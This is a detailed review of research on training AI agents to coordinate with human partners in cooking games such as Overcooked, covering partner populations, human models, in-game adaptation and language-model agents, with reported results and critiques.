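The best response to the ordinary clone did worse with the simulated person than a self-play agent did. The best responses to the improved clones, which included a version with most of the network frozen during cloning, scored highest in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by a slim margin. They also tended to stay out of their partner's way, while self-play agents often forced the partner to change course.

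All the agents in this experiment trained on the same variety of kitchens, and a good human model still helped. A bad one did harm, so it isn't enough for the partner to be different from the agent. However, the test included no real people. Yang and colleagues conclude that without a sufficiently good human model, assuming optimal play works well in Overcooked.

### People as noisy but consistent

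Researchers can also replace most of the recordings with an assumption about how people choose. The usual one, Boltzmann rationality, is that people tend to do what pays best but make random errors, and that costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. Formally, the probability that a person produces a trajectory τ, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β · G(τ))

where G(τ) is the return and β sets the degree of rationality. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and as β grows the person approaches perfect play. The model needs no recordings if the designer already knows the reward.

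Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object that people's errors are not independent of one another. They describe a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B for the fifth day, because it treats every choice as a fresh draw. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the formula to policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

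where J(π) is the expected return of policy π. In this model a person has one policy and keeps it, so earlier choices help to reveal which policy it is.

Suppose 80% of commuters favour route B, 20% favour route A, and each takes their favourite route on 90% of days. The probability that an unknown commuter takes A is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. If that commuter takes A four days in a row, the odds that they favour A become 0.2 × 0.9⁴ to 0.8 × 0.1⁴, or about 1,640 to 1, and the predicted probability of A on the fifth day rises to 0.90. A model that ignores the commuter's earlier choices would still predict 0.26.

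Overcooked has too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a network that takes the state and a random vector as input, with each vector giving a different policy. The training objective favours policies that score well and differ from one another. Laidlaw and Dragan then used this network to generate thousands of games, and trained a second network on those games to predict a player's next action from the earlier ones.

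On recordings of human play from the 2019 study, in three kitchens, neither a self-play policy nor Boltzmann rationality predicted people's actions better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a behavioral clone. It was trained without human recordings and based its predictions only on what the player had done so far in a game of less than three minutes.

Laidlaw and Dragan's model was less impressive as a training partner. When paired with a cloned proxy, agents trained with the model scored higher than agents trained with a Boltzmann-rational partner, and came close to the score of the clone-trained agent. Remembering the partner's earlier actions should have let the agents benefit from the partner's consistency, but it made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that agents with memory are hard to train. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a smaller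 change to the original formula by letting β vary with the state, so that the model can expect more mistakes in some situations than in others.

### Human models in 2026

A single clone trained on both hurried and careful players learns a mixture of the two. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) aims to let a designer steer imitation towards different styles using "inner speech". For sample games in Overcooked, the paper lists the closest verbal description at regular intervals. In the Cramped Room layout, all four descriptions are of a cook who grabs onions quickly and puts speed before precision, with similarity scores of about 0.91. In Coordination Ring, all five are of a cook who adjusts its movements to avoid congestion. Such descriptions would be useful for requesting a particular kind of training partner, but a high similarity score doesn't mean that a real person in a hurry would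 play that way.

*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* breaks play into skills, each linking a distinct stretch of human behaviour to a response from the agent. The tests paired the agent with clones of human players and, following the procedure of the 2019 study, with real people. Teams of a person and this agent scored 22% to 47% higher than teams of a person and HiPT, a rival method. The comparison is between two complete methods, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the human data.

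## Can an agent learn to work with people without data on people?

In Overcooked, an agent can learn to work with people without data on people. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population of simulated partners that play in many different ways, and does not use recordings of people. Strouse and colleagues used this method to outscore agents trained with clones of human players. Later methods also use varied simulated partners but create the variety in other ways.

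### How Fictitious Co-Play works

In the first stage, Strouse and colleagues trained 32 partner agents in self-play, each from different random starting weights. Because the agents never trained together, they could settle on different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around the Coordination Ring kitchen.

A person may also be much less skilled than a fully trained agent. To prepare for that, the researchers saved a copy of each agent, called a checkpoint, every 10 million steps of training. They kept three checkpoints per agent: the first, which acts at random; the last; and the one that earned closest to half of the last one's reward. This gave 96 partners. The weaker ones required no extra training because they were earlier versions of the final agents.

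In the second stage, a new agent learns the best response to the whole population:

π* = argmax_π (1/96) Σₖ J(π, πₖ)

where J is the team's expected return and πₖ is the policy of partner k. Each training episode pairs the new agent with one partner, picked at random. The partners no longer learn, so all the adapting falls to the new agent. If it always walked clockwise, it would block every partner that walks the other way, and if it waited for its partner to fetch the tomatoes, it would earn little with one that acts at random. The best average goes to an agent that can cope with all of them. The network also has a memory of the episode so far, which lets it respond to what its current partner has been doing.

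The closest alternative is population play, in which 32 agents train with one another and all keep learning. When the players share a reward, training together encourages them to play alike, so the population loses much of its variety.

Fictitious Co-Play saves human effort but not computing. Each agent trained for a billion steps, which would take more than six years of continuous play at five steps a second, the speed of the games with people.

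### Why weak partners help

Strouse and colleagues tested variants of the method with a clone of human players as the partner. Agents trained with all three checkpoints delivered an average of 10.6 soups per episode, while agents trained only with the finished partners delivered 4.7. Giving the finished partners different network designs raised the lower score to 7.0, but adding different designs to the full population did not help. With a partner that acted at random, agents trained with all three checkpoints delivered 8.6 soups, and those trained only with finished partners delivered 1.0.

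The number of partners mattered less than their mix of skill levels. Training with 12 partners of mixed skill, drawn from four self-play agents instead of 32, still led to a score of 8.4 with the clone, much better than training with 32 experts. With 128 self-play agents, the score was 10.8.

People's slow pace probably explains part of this. Human players in the study rarely moved, whereas a fully trained self-play agent keeps moving. An agent trained only with experts has had little practice with a partner who blocks its way for several seconds. An untrained network imitates a beginner poorly, because it acts at random rather than slowly, but it does leave most of the work to its teammate.

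### The test with 114 people

Each participant played 20 one-minute episodes, four in each of the five kitchens, with agents in random order. Participants earned ten cents per soup, and their average bonus was $6.74, or between three and four soups per episode across all agents.

The table compares the Fictitious Co-Play agent with each of the others. The t statistic is the difference divided by its standard error, and every difference favours Fictitious Co-Play.

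| Compared with | Soups delivered | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | t = 12.3, p < .001 | t = 4.9, p < .001 |
| Population play | t = 8.2, p < .001 | t = 2.5, p = .011 |
| Agent trained with a human clone | t = 7.8, p < .001 | t = 2.0, p = .047 |
| Fictitious Co-Play with finished partners only | t = 14.4, p < .001 | t = 3.0, p = .003 |

The result for soups is solid, and the agent did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. People's preferences are less clear-cut, since the preference over the clone-trained agent only just meets the usual .05 significance threshold, and people sometimes preferred a different agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues report a "strong subjective preference" over all the baselines, but that description fits the comparison with self-play better than the one with the clone-trained agent.

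When asked, participants preferred the clone-trained agent to the population-play agent (p = .003), although teams with either agent delivered about the same number of soups. One participant noticed that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the person moved.

In kitchens with two pots, the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally, as people did. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot, including the clone-trained agent, although its 2019 counterpart had used both. So an agent trained without human data came closer to this human habit than one trained with it. But the Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained with 96 varied partners, while the clone-trained agent had trained with one weak model of a person, which had learned from only about 6,000 timesteps of play per kitchen. A good set of human models might have done better.

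Although the agent was trained without human data, such data played a small part in the method's development. The researchers chose to use 32 self-play agents after testing different population sizes with the clone, which was built from human data.

### Rewarding partners for being different

Fictitious Co-Play leaves the variety of conventions to chance, and 32 separately trained agents may still end up playing in much the same way. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, describe maximum-entropy population training (MEP) as a variant that pays the partners a bonus for variety during the first stage. The bonus is the population entropy, which measures how unpredictable an action is if nobody knows which partner will choose it. For n partners, the objective is

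J_MEP = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π̄(· | sₜ)) ) ]

π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

where π̄ is the average of the partners' policies, H is entropy, and α sets the weight of the bonus. The second stage is again a best response to the population.

The entropy of the average policy splits into two parts:

H(π̄) = (1/n) Σᵢ H(πᵢ) + (1/n) Σᵢ KL(πᵢ ‖ π̄)

The first part measures how random each partner is by itself. The second is the average KL divergence of the partners from the average of all the partners. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

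If two partners in the narrow corridor from the first section both always keep right, the bonus is 0. If one always keeps right and the other always keeps left, it is ln 2, or about 0.69, all from the second part. If both toss a coin every time, it is also about 0.69, but all from the first part. The last two populations get the same bonus, even though an agent can learn to recognise a partner who always keeps left and can learn nothing useful from a coin toss. The game's reward helps distinguish them, because a partner who tosses a coin bumps into its own copy half the time.

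*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) produces consistent differences more directly. It penalizes each partner for entering certain states, such as a particular square of the kitchen, so the partner has to complete the task some other way. Blocking a state that every solution requires, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would produce a useless partner, so the method gradually selects such states less often.

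One of its tests has four agents start in the middle of a five-by-five grid and spread out to four goals. The agents can divide the goals in 4! = 24 equally good ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but 77 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 987 and 236, and state-blocking agents scored 982 and 957. State blocking's advantage with unfamiliar partners is large, but the test involves little besides the choice of convention, which is the problem the method addresses.

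Partners also take up memory and computing time, because each normally has its own network. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (Hui, Yu and colleagues, 2025) fits a whole population into one network, with a shared body and a small output module for each partner. A penalty discourages the modules from choosing the same action in the same situation; without it, the partners soon acted alike.

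In five-player Hanabi, the average score with unfamiliar agents rose from 6.2 with two partners to 11.4 with five. It stayed at 11.4 with eight and fell to 9.1 with 15. Two other methods also did worse with 15 partners than with eight, and Hui and colleagues don't identify the cause. They tested only with artificial partners, so the best number of partners for an agent that will play with humans could be different.

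### The person who wants tomato soup

All of these methods train partners to earn the game's reward, but a person may want something else. Yu and colleagues show the problem in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, which accepts soups made of three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup earns points faster. Every partner in their Fictitious Co-Play population learned to make onion soup, and so did the agent that trained with them. When a person starts to fill a pot with tomatoes, this agent adds onions, and the mixed soup earns no points.

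Checkpoints don't solve this, because a half-trained onion cook is still an onion cook. Yu and colleagues instead give each training partner a hidden reward of its own:

R_w(s, a₁, a₂) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(s, a₁, a₂)

Each φₖ records whether an event happened, such as someone picking up an onion or delivering soup, and the weight wₖ is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. A partner with a positive weight for tomatoes and a negative one for onions will fetch tomatoes even though onions earn more reward.

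For each random draw of the weights, the method trains a pair of agents, one for the hidden reward and one for the game's reward, and keeps the first as a partner. Different weights often lead to the same behaviour, so the method counts how often each event occurs with each partner and selects a set whose counts differ as much as possible. The final population has 36 members, half of them MEP partners. Without the selection step, the population had 54 members, but the resulting agent did worse in two of three kitchens.

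Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy there is a hidden reward that makes it part of an equilibrium. A reward of zero for everything already meets this condition, since no policy can then do better than any other. The proof therefore doesn't help in choosing hidden rewards, nor does it guarantee that the method can represent every player who doesn't adapt. In practice, the method covers only preferences about events that the designer listed.

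With a scripted partner that only puts tomatoes into pots, the hidden-preference agent scored 278 in Distant Tomato, compared with 16 for Fictitious Co-Play and 20 for MEP. Tests with the 2019 clones of human players would not have shown this difference, because those clones work only in onion kitchens. In those kitchens, the hidden-preference agent was clearly ahead of MEP in only one of three layouts.

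Sixty volunteers, split into five groups with one kitchen each, then played with the agents. They first played as they liked and ranked the agents by helpfulness, clearly preferring the hidden-preference agent. Next, they tried to score as high as possible. In Distant Tomato, the Fictitious Co-Play agent wrongly added to a pot of tomatoes 0.37 times on average. The hidden-preference agent did so 0.21 times, and it was the only agent that ever added the missing tomatoes. In a kitchen with three pots and several recipes, it scored 383 with people, while the other agents scored between 317 and 324.

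The tomato problem does occur with real people, though much less often than with the scripted partner. People who are trying to score may give up on tomatoes once they see what the agent is doing, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that players can adapt to the agent. Preparing an agent for tomato cooks did little harm to its score with people who preferred onions. It scored 340 with them, within the range of the other three agents.

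### Generating new partners

A population is still a finite list of policies. GAMMA, the method in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replaces the list with a model that can produce new partners. It pairs members of an existing population with one another, records 100,000 games, and trains the model, a variational autoencoder, on the recordings.

The model has two halves. The encoder, q, turns a recorded game τ into a code z, 16 numbers that summarise how the player plays. The decoder, p, predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. Training maximizes, on average over the recorded games,

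Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, τ up to t) − β · KL( q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

The first term is behaviour cloning with z as an extra input, so one model can imitate many styles without blending them into an average player. The second term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, N(0, I), so that a code drawn at random from it is likely to give a usable partner. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning with a new partner in every episode.

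A few dozen human games are enough to steer the model. The researchers encode these games and average the codes to get z̄. They then draw partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I) and fine-tune the model slightly on the human games. Nearly all the training data are still simulated, and the human games mainly determine which region of the code space is sampled.

Eighty people played one-minute games in two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a harder version of it with both onions and tomatoes. The table shows average team scores for seven of the nine agents.

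| Partners in training | Recordings of people | Counter Circuit | Version with tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | No | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generated from that population | No | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| MEP population | No | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generated from that population | No | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Human clone | Yes | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generated from human games only | Yes | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generated from MEP population, steered by human games | Yes | 91.1 | 93.1 |

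Generated partners roughly doubled the scores of the agent based on Fictitious Co-Play. For MEP, the gain in Counter Circuit was not statistically significant (p = .64), and the average fell in the second kitchen with human games alone. The steered agent had the highest average in both kitchens.

But its lead over the best earlier methods is smaller than the 60% and 43% stated in the paper's text. In the paper's table of scores, the lead is 20% over MEP in Counter Circuit and 9% over the clone-trained agent in the other kitchen, and the 9% lead is not significant (p = .43).

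The clone-trained agent beat Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. The GAMMA study built its Fictitious Co-Play population from eight self-play agents instead of 32, but in the original tests that reduction lowered the score only from 10.6 to 9.1. The two studies also used different training algorithms, amounts of training and kitchens. Whether human data or simulated variety works better evidently depends on such details, so neither ranking should count as a general result.

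The two agents missing from the table show a limit of generated partners. The first trained with a population from CoMeDi, a method that looks for partners who score badly with one another, on the theory that they must have different conventions. CoMeDi also has a safeguard against deliberate sabotage. In the kitchen with tomatoes, it never produced a tomato cook, because an onion cook and a tomato cook can ruin the pots beyond recovery. The first agent scored 27.1 with people. The second, which trained with partners generated from the same population, scored only 34.7. The model that generated these partners could recombine the styles in its recordings, but it didn't produce any partners who made tomato soup.

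### Partners with human reaction times

Simulated partners usually react at once and notice everything. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) remove these advantages by applying limits from published research on human perception and movement. Their game is a version of Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land gently between two flags. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can do the whole task alone.

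| Limit on the partner | Range across the population |
|---|---|
| Average time to process what is on screen | 80–110 ms |
| Average time to carry out a movement | 60–80 ms |
| Average recovery time before the next input | 120–150 ms |
| Shortest possible key press | 80 ms |
| Smallest noticeable change in speed | 7–11% |
| Smallest noticeable change in angle | 4.5–8% |

The first two delays total 140 to 190 ms. Each partner has its own average delays, and individual delays vary around them, with an occasional long lapse. The percentages follow Weber's law, under which the smallest change a person can notice is a roughly constant proportion of the current value. Simmons and colleagues trained 45 such partners to land the craft alone. They received no reward for seeming human or for being different from one another, so any hesitation in their play comes from doing as well as they can within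 their limits.

In a small pilot, 20 people from the researchers' department and their colleagues each played ten solo games. Simmons and colleagues compared them with the simulated players on 22 features using energy distance, which measures how far apart two groups are while allowing for variation within each. The constrained partners were 4.1 from the people, and unconstrained agents were 7.4 from them. Two random halves of the human group were about 1.2 apart, so the limits closed roughly half of the gap between the unconstrained agents and that baseline.

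The improvement was uneven. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times a second, compared with 1.6 for the constrained partners and 6.1 for the unconstrained agents. But people left all the controls alone about 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the constrained partners, and took more than twice as long as those partners to correct a tilt (286 ms). One possible reason is that the constrained partners still receive the craft's exact turning speed, so they can infer a tilt they are not supposed to detect. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

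They then tested the agents with new partners. The agent trained with constrained partners averaged 203 with others of that kind and 267 with partners from three other methods. The Fictitious Co-Play agent averaged 280 with its own kind and 233 with the rest. Constrained partners were the hardest for every agent, so an agent that trains with them can expect a higher score when it moves on to others, and these averages are not clear evidence that training with them is better. In comparisons using partners unfamiliar to both agents, the agent trained with constrained partners was level with Fictitious Co-Play and with an agent from population-based training.

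All of these teams consisted of programs. A study in which 100 people would play alone and with each type of agent had not yet been run when the paper appeared in October 2026. It will also test whether the agents that do well with simulated partners are the ones that do well with people. Until that study is done, there is no direct evidence that partners with human reaction times prepare an agent for people better than earlier populations of simulated partners do.

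### How much of the variety has to be human?

Programs, like people, can follow conflicting conventions, such as which way to walk around a kitchen. They can also differ in skill, at least in the form that Fictitious Co-Play uses. An untrained network that stands in the way obstructs its teammate just as a hesitant person does, which may be why such a crude substitute for a beginner helps so much.

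Slow reactions and a liking for tomatoes are closer to what sets people apart. A designer can build these traits into simulated partners without recording any games, but only by drawing on other knowledge of people, either a list of things that players might care about or decades of laboratory measurements. This reduces data collection but raises the risk of overlooking something, because a designer can include only the preferences they have thought of, whereas a recording may contain some that no designer expected.

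The GAMMA study gives an estimate of how much recordings of human games add when the training partners are already varied. Two of its agents used the same MEP population and the same kind of model, but only one also used the human games. That agent scored 10 points higher in Counter Circuit and 5 points higher in the kitchen with tomatoes. Each score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points, so the first gain is probably real and the second could be chance. Both gains are modest, but the agent had only a few dozen human games to learn from.

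Recordings of people should help most where people share a habit that the rules of the game don't favour. Suppose 80% of people keep right in the corridor, but the training population is split evenly between left and right. The agent learns to deal with both kinds of partner but has no reason to prefer either side at the start, so it passes a new person at the first attempt only half the time. With recordings, it would start on the right and pass 80% of people at the first attempt.

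## How can an agent adjust to a particular player during a match?

An adaptive agent uses the player's earlier actions to work out what kind of partner it has, and changes its play to suit. An agent can also cope with many players without telling them apart. For example, if it always leaves the narrow path free for its partner, it will rarely collide with anyone, though it wastes time with partners who would have kept clear anyway. A single policy with a memory, such as the Fictitious Co-Play agent, could learn either behaviour.

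In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that training with a varied population often produces a policy that tolerates different partners rather than adapting to them, because tolerance is easier to learn. They illustrate this with a guessing game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and picks one of four letters. Bob sees the letter and either guesses the number or passes. He gains a point for a right guess, loses one for a wrong guess, and scores 0 for passing. He then learns the number.

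If Alice gives each number its own letter, she has 4! = 24 possible codes. If Bob ignores earlier rounds and considers every code equally likely, he loses half a point per guess on average, so he should always pass. If he instead remembers what the letters meant, he can pass on the first three new letters, infer the fourth, and score about 13 points. In the experiment, a single Bob trained with many Alices did about as well as an adaptive agent when the pool of Alices was small, but did worse than it as the pool grew.

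### Which way does the player walk?

The Coordination Ring kitchen shows how such inference can work. Suppose there are two equally common types of player. The clockwise type takes a clockwise step with probability 0.9, and the anticlockwise type does so with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule updates the agent's belief after each observed action:

P(type | actions) ∝ P(type) × Π P(action | type)

After one clockwise step, the belief in the clockwise type is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. After two steps, it is 0.405 / (0.405 + 0.045) = 0.9.

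Now suppose the agent has to fetch a plate. The anticlockwise route takes 4 timesteps and the clockwise route takes 6, but meeting the player head-on adds 6 timesteps to either route. If p is the probability that the player is walking clockwise, the anticlockwise route takes 4 + 6p timesteps on average and the clockwise route takes 6 + 6(1 − p).

| Clockwise steps seen | Belief in the clockwise type | p | Agent goes clockwise | Agent goes anticlockwise |
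|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 8.4 timesteps | 7.6 timesteps |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 7.5 timesteps | 8.5 timesteps |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 7.0 timesteps | 9.0 timesteps |

The agent starts with the shorter route and switches after a single clockwise step.

The method fails if the player fits neither type. For example, a player might always walk clockwise with onions and anticlockwise with plates. After ten steps in each direction, the odds in favour of the anticlockwise type are (0.21/0.09)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the agent always goes anticlockwise. It takes 4 timesteps when the player has a plate and 10 when the player has an onion, an average of 7. An agent that noticed the player's rule would average 5. Bayes' rule only compares the types on the list, so near-certainty about a type doesn't mean it describes the player well.

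Another problem is that the agent adapts slowly when a player changes direction. After ten clockwise steps in a row, the odds are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of the clockwise type. Each anticlockwise step then divides the odds by 7, so the agent needs six of them before it favours the other type.

### Finding the types in human games

Real players aren't labelled by type, so researchers look for types in recorded play. In *Coordination With Humans Via Strategy Matching*, Zhao, Simmons and Admoni (2022) used the 2019 recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked. They turned each game into a sequence of subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and grouped teams with similar sequences. For each group, they fitted a clone and estimated a reward from the group's games, then trained a policy on that reward with the clone as its partner. This produced a small library of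 policies, each for a different way of sharing the work.

During a match, the agent also uses each policy to predict the player's actions. After every step, the error of policy πₖ grows by

maxₐ πₖ(a | s) − πₖ(a_player | s)

which is 0 if the player took the action that the policy made most probable. Older errors count for less. Policies with smaller errors get more weight, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted vote.

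The weighting formula caps the weight of each of the K policies at 1/(K − 1), so with five policies even a perfect predictor gets a weight of at most 1/4. The agent may therefore blend strategies when it should pick one.

In the test, 125 people played one-minute rounds in the five standard kitchens with this agent and with one trained with a single clone. Teams with the adaptive agent served significantly more orders in Cramped Room (p = .009) and Forced Coordination (p < .001), but not in the other three kitchens. In Coordination Ring, where reading the player's direction should help, people preferred the agent that did not adapt (p = .003).

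Zhao and colleagues suspect that the policies in the library were too alike, and the blended vote may have made this worse. Their agent also tries to follow the same team strategy as the player, but in simulation some pairs of different strategies did better than matching ones.

### Keeping up with a change of strategy

TALENTS, the method in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, finds its partner types in simulated games. Like GAMMA, it uses a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder compresses 50 timesteps of a partner's play into eight numbers and predicts the partner's next 50 actions. TALENTS groups these eight-number codes into clusters and trains a single agent with partners generated from every cluster. During training, the agent receives the label of its partner's cluster, which makes some actions more likely and others less.

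In a match the agent has to infer the label. It keeps a weight w for each of the K clusters and updates the weights after every action a of its partner:

w′(c) ∝ w(c) · p(a | c)^η

w(c) ← (1 − α) · w′(c) + α/K

With η = 1 the first line is Bayes' rule, and a smaller η makes each action count for less. The second line, called fixed share, returns a little weight to every cluster so that none is ruled out. TALENTS uses η = 0.2 and α = 0.4. With the two types on the ring, an α of 0.4 caps each belief at 0.8. After ten clockwise steps, the agent then needs only one anticlockwise step, instead of six, to change which type it favours, but a stray step has the same effect.

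The paper's guarantee limits how much worse the agent predicts the partner's actions than the best sequence of clusters chosen in hindsight. This doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that, with an entirely new kind of partner, the agent will do no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy, because good predictions don't ensure a good score.

The researchers tested TALENTS with 12 unfamiliar simulated partners that each preferred certain jobs, such as washing plates. The table shows average scores for the three methods, all trained on the same population of partners with job preferences.

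| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

On the ring, TALENTS scored about the same as the single best response. When both trained on a Fictitious Co-Play population instead, TALENTS scored 596 and the single best response scored 289, so the benefit depends heavily on the training partners.

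Two more simulations come closer to isolating the effect of inference. In the first, the agent scored 651 with only one cluster, which leaves nothing to infer, and 866 with 11 clusters, but with 4 or 16 it did no better than with one. In the second, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game. A version of the agent without fixed share failed to update its belief and scored less in the second half.

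The study also had 119 participants, who each played a four-minute game with each of the three agents in one of three kitchens (Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination). Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents (p < .05). Participants also rated TALENTS higher than the single best response for fluency and trustworthiness. But nobody played with a version that could not update its belief, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from adapting during the game.

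### Predicting the player's next task

"Theory of mind" is the psychological term for reasoning about what others want, believe or intend. Ni and colleagues apply it in a narrow sense: their networks predict which object the partner will use next, and how. The method first groups simulated partners by how well they play together:

s(A, B) = [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)] / [J(A₁, A₂) + J(B₁, B₂)]

Here A and B are two pairs that trained separately, the subscripts mark the two players, and J is the team's score. If each pair scores 200 on its own and the mixed teams average 150, the similarity is 0.75. The method trains a specialist best response to each group of similar partners.

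It also trains a prediction network for each group and a global one on all groups together. During a game, each network estimates the probability of 44 possible intentions, such as picking up an onion from the pile. The agent adds up the KL divergence between each group's predictions and the global ones, and uses the specialist of the group with the smallest total. At the start of a game it has no history, so it picks a specialist at random.

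The tests covered seven kitchens and used ten unfamiliar simulated partners, but no human players. The method matched or beat a single best response in six kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was restricted. In Counter Circuit, it also gained more than the single best response did as the training population grew from 5 to 75 partners.

The results give little reason to think that predicting intentions matters much here. Cutting the list of intentions from 44 to 11 or 6, or predicting button presses instead, changed the average score only slightly. The training labels also assume that players never change their minds on the way to an object or press the wrong key, which is more likely to hold for programs than for people.

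### Partners driven by language models

The agents described so far had to train for their kitchens. A language model already has a lot of general knowledge about cooking and teamwork, so it might infer a player's intention without such training. Game companies are also trying language models in teammates such as PUBG Ally and Ubisoft's Teammates, but the systems discussed here are research prototypes in versions of Overcooked.

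An early example is *ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). It turns the state of the kitchen into text, and the language model writes an analysis, predicts what the teammate intends and chooses a skill, such as fetching an onion. Another module checks that the skill is possible, and a controller turns it into movements. If the teammate does something else, the agent corrects its prediction. When paired with clones of human players, ProAgent scored on average more than 10% higher than the best earlier method.

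It did much worse in a harder version of the game. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) paired several agents with simulated partners that favoured different jobs. The table shows the agents' average scores in the Ring kitchen, including those of BayesBeliefAgent, the paper's own system.

| Agent | Partners who plate and wash | Partners who chop and fill pots | Partners who fetch ingredients |
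|---|---|---|---|
| TALENTS | 1,019 | 935 | 1,237 |
| GAMMA | 1,124 | 649 | 864 |
| BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-4o | 663 | 231 | 506 |
| BayesBeliefAgent with GPT-5.2 | 705 | 285 | 470 |
| ProAgent with GPT-4o | 313 | 161 | 271 |
| ProAgent with GPT-5.2 | 200 | 172 | 337 |

ProAgent sometimes adapted poorly even when it read its partner correctly. In the Open kitchen, it identified the partner's current skill 78% of the time, but in 41% of those correct cases it still chose or continued something that did not fit, often because it was finishing an earlier plan.

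BayesBeliefAgent was no better at identifying skills (79%), but it reduced the 41% to 20%. It uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the partner's skill, and checks how probable the partner's latest moves were under its previous estimate. If they were very improbable and the estimate had been stable and confident, it drops its current plan and prompts the language model for a new one. Such a check could also detect a player who fits no type, which a comparison between types cannot do.

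With the plating and washing partners in the Open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent replanned twice per game and scored 1,533, while a version that replanned every ten timesteps did so 43 times and scored 1,490. However, TALENTS or GAMMA scored higher than BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, though in one case by only three points. The results may not hold for newer language models, and Goel and colleagues leave tests with human players to future work.

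Delay also matters when an agent plays with people. The game in the TALENTS study ran at ten timesteps a second, so a model that took two seconds to answer would be responding to the kitchen as it was 20 timesteps earlier. *DPMT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two language models that run in parallel. A large, slow one infers what the partner knows, how they like to work and what they intend. A smaller, faster one uses these conclusions to choose the next task.

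In one experiment, DPMT played with a partner controlled by a human who followed fixed strategies. It averaged 121 points on a ring-shaped map and 101 on a map with a narrow passage, while an earlier language-model agent averaged 99 and 60. Without the partner-modelling part, DPMT's scores fell to 44 and 23. This drop overstates the benefit of partner modelling, because removing that part also removes all the help the small model gets from the large one. A person following a script is also easier to model than one who plays freely.

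*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) turns a language model's reasoning into a tree of decision rules. It reports the score, the number of queries to the model and the average decision time. The last two matter because an agent that scores well when the game pauses for its decisions may be useless in real time.

### When the player adapts too

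People also adjust to their partners. *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2021) examined this in Team Space Fortress, a game in which two spaceships attack a fortress. One player, the bait, draws the fortress's fire. When the fortress shoots, its shield opens at the back, and the other player, the shooter, can destroy it. In teams of two people, players who changed their style with a new partner tended to be on teams that performed better.

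The adaptive agent in this study has a library of 13 bait and 11 shooter policies, and a table of how well each pair scores. It finds the library policy that best predicts the player's recent actions, then looks up the best partner for that policy. In the experiment, the agent switched policies only between one-minute games, although the method could also run during a game.

The analysis covered 71 people, who each played 15 games with one kind of agent. The adaptive agent chose its policy as described, the fixed agent kept one randomly chosen policy, and the random agent drew a new policy for every game. When people were shooters, teams with the adaptive agent scored 42.3% more than teams with the random agent (p = .008). They also outscored teams with the fixed agent in games 6 to 8, but those teams caught up as people learned to work with the partner they had been given, and the difference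 over the last ten games was not significant (p = .122).

Human learning of this kind can hide an agent's faults. The fixed agent would look about as good as the adaptive one in the last few games, although the person had done all the adjusting. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the 2019 Overcooked study, where people learned to keep out of the self-play agents' path in Cramped Room. Changing partners often limits the effect. In the human study of *CooT* (2025), each person plays seven games with seven different agents in each of three kitchens. This design is good for measuring how well people and agents play together when they first meet, but it can't show how they would play after a month together.

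When people played the bait, the adaptive agent had no significant advantage (p = .520). It matched most of them to the same type, so it chose the same shooter policy 90% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that people may play the bait in similar ways, or that the library doesn't represent them well. In the second case, the agent picks the nearest type on its list even if none is close, as with the onion-and-plate player on the ring.

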